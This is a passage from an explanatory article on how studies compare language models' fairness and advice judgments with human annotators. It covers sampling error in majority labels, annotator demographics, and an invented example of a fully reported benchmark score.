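| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 60.2% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.1% | 60.0% |

Phi-4-14B, a small model, scored better than much larger ones on both measures. The models agreed with people most often when the share was very large or very small, and people also agreed with one another in those cases. Most models were stricter than people about divisions in which they would have preferred another pirate's share. When a swap would have helped both sides, every model took it more than 80% of the time, while people did so less than half the time.

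The most common of four answers is an unreliable guide to what most people think. If 60% of the population would accept a share, a majority of four randomly chosen people would accept it only 48% of the time. They would tie 35% of the time, and a majority would reject it 18% of the time. The published margin of error for the second column is about two points, but it is calculated as if the 1,500 responses were independent. A margin based on 372 questions would be nearly four points.

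The human answers also depended heavily on the question used to measure fairness. People said their share was acceptable in 73% of cases, but chose to keep it rather than swap it in only 31%. Anyone claiming that a model is stricter than people therefore has to specify the question.

Most participants lived in the United States or Canada, and all had a "Master's" qualification, which is a label for experienced crowd workers, not a university degree. The finding covers how such people judge their own share of imaginary goods, and doesn't extend to people in other countries or to judgments about how a moderator should treat Muslims and Lutherans. When the researchers trained Phi-4-14B on the human answers, it learned to repeat the most common answer to the questions about acceptability. They concluded that the current data is too limited to teach a model the range of human views.

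Taubenfeld and colleagues had more people per item, though their study concerns advice rather than fairness. Ten people judged which of two actions was better in each of 2,262 scenarios, and 550 people took part in total. The scenarios cover dispositions such as empathy and impulsiveness. In one, somebody has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. The researchers then asked 25 models for advice, 20 times per scenario, and told them to commit to one action.

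When people were evenly divided, a typical model still gave the same advice more than 90% of the time. Ten models from different families also agreed with one another at least 83% of the time, so switching to another assistant would rarely have changed the advice. Taubenfeld and colleagues are concerned that one model may push millions of users in the same direction, though they don't argue that a model should give random advice when people disagree.

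When at least eight of the ten people agreed, some of the strongest models still recommended the opposite in 15% to 20% of cases, and small models often did little better than chance. In the Iceland trip case, everyone preferred to wait, but Grok 4 advised booking.

Part of that failure rate may come from the labels. If the wider population is evenly split on a scenario, at least eight of ten randomly chosen people will still pick the same action 11% of the time. A model that recommends the other action then counts as a failure, even though the population has no consensus. Unanimous scenarios are more reliable evidence, because an evenly split population produces ten identical answers only 0.2% of the time.

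People could also say the two actions were about equally good, and 7% of answers did. The researchers counted each of these answers as half a vote for each action. Ten people who called the actions equal therefore look the same as five people choosing each action, but leaving out these answers didn't change the main conclusions.

About 93% of the ratings came from people in the United States and England. Taubenfeld and colleagues report that the share of answers favoring each trait was similar across nationalities, ages and genders. For empathy, it was 42% among American, English and other raters alike. But groups with equal averages can still give opposite answers to individual scenarios, and the few raters from other countries can't represent the rest of the world. The results support claims about how models compare with American and English raters on everyday advice, but a similar study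 of fairness would need its own labels.

### A properly reported score

*Fair Like Us?* recommends reporting results separately for items people agree on and items they don't, as Taubenfeld and colleagues did. A full report also identifies the annotators and gives the exact question they answered. The table gives an invented example for a benchmark of comment pairs.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
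| Target population | Adults in the United States |
| Pool | 600 people from an online panel, including 120 Muslims; answers weighted to match the population by religion and education |
| Question | "In your own opinion, would it be unfair to delete only one of these comments?" |
| Numbers | 300 pairs, 20 annotators per pair, 10 pairs per person |
| Exclusions | 25 people who failed clear control items, with their backgrounds published; no pairs dropped for disagreement |
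| Spread of opinion | The average majority share is 74% |
| Score against the majority | 80%, with a 95% interval of 75% to 84% |
| Score against individuals | 68%, where the ceiling is 74% |
| Score by consensus | 93% on the 100 pairs with at least 80% agreement; 73.5% on the other 200 |
| Agreement by group | 61% with Muslim annotators, give or take 5 points; 68% with others, give or take 2 |
| Stability | Another 20 people per pair from the same panel would reverse about 30 of the 300 majority labels |
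| Data | Each answer, with an anonymous code for the annotator and broad background categories |

If there is room for only one sentence, it could read: "The model matched the majority view of a weighted panel of 600 American adults on 80% of 300 comment pairs, and agreed with 68% of all individual answers but 61% of those from Muslims."
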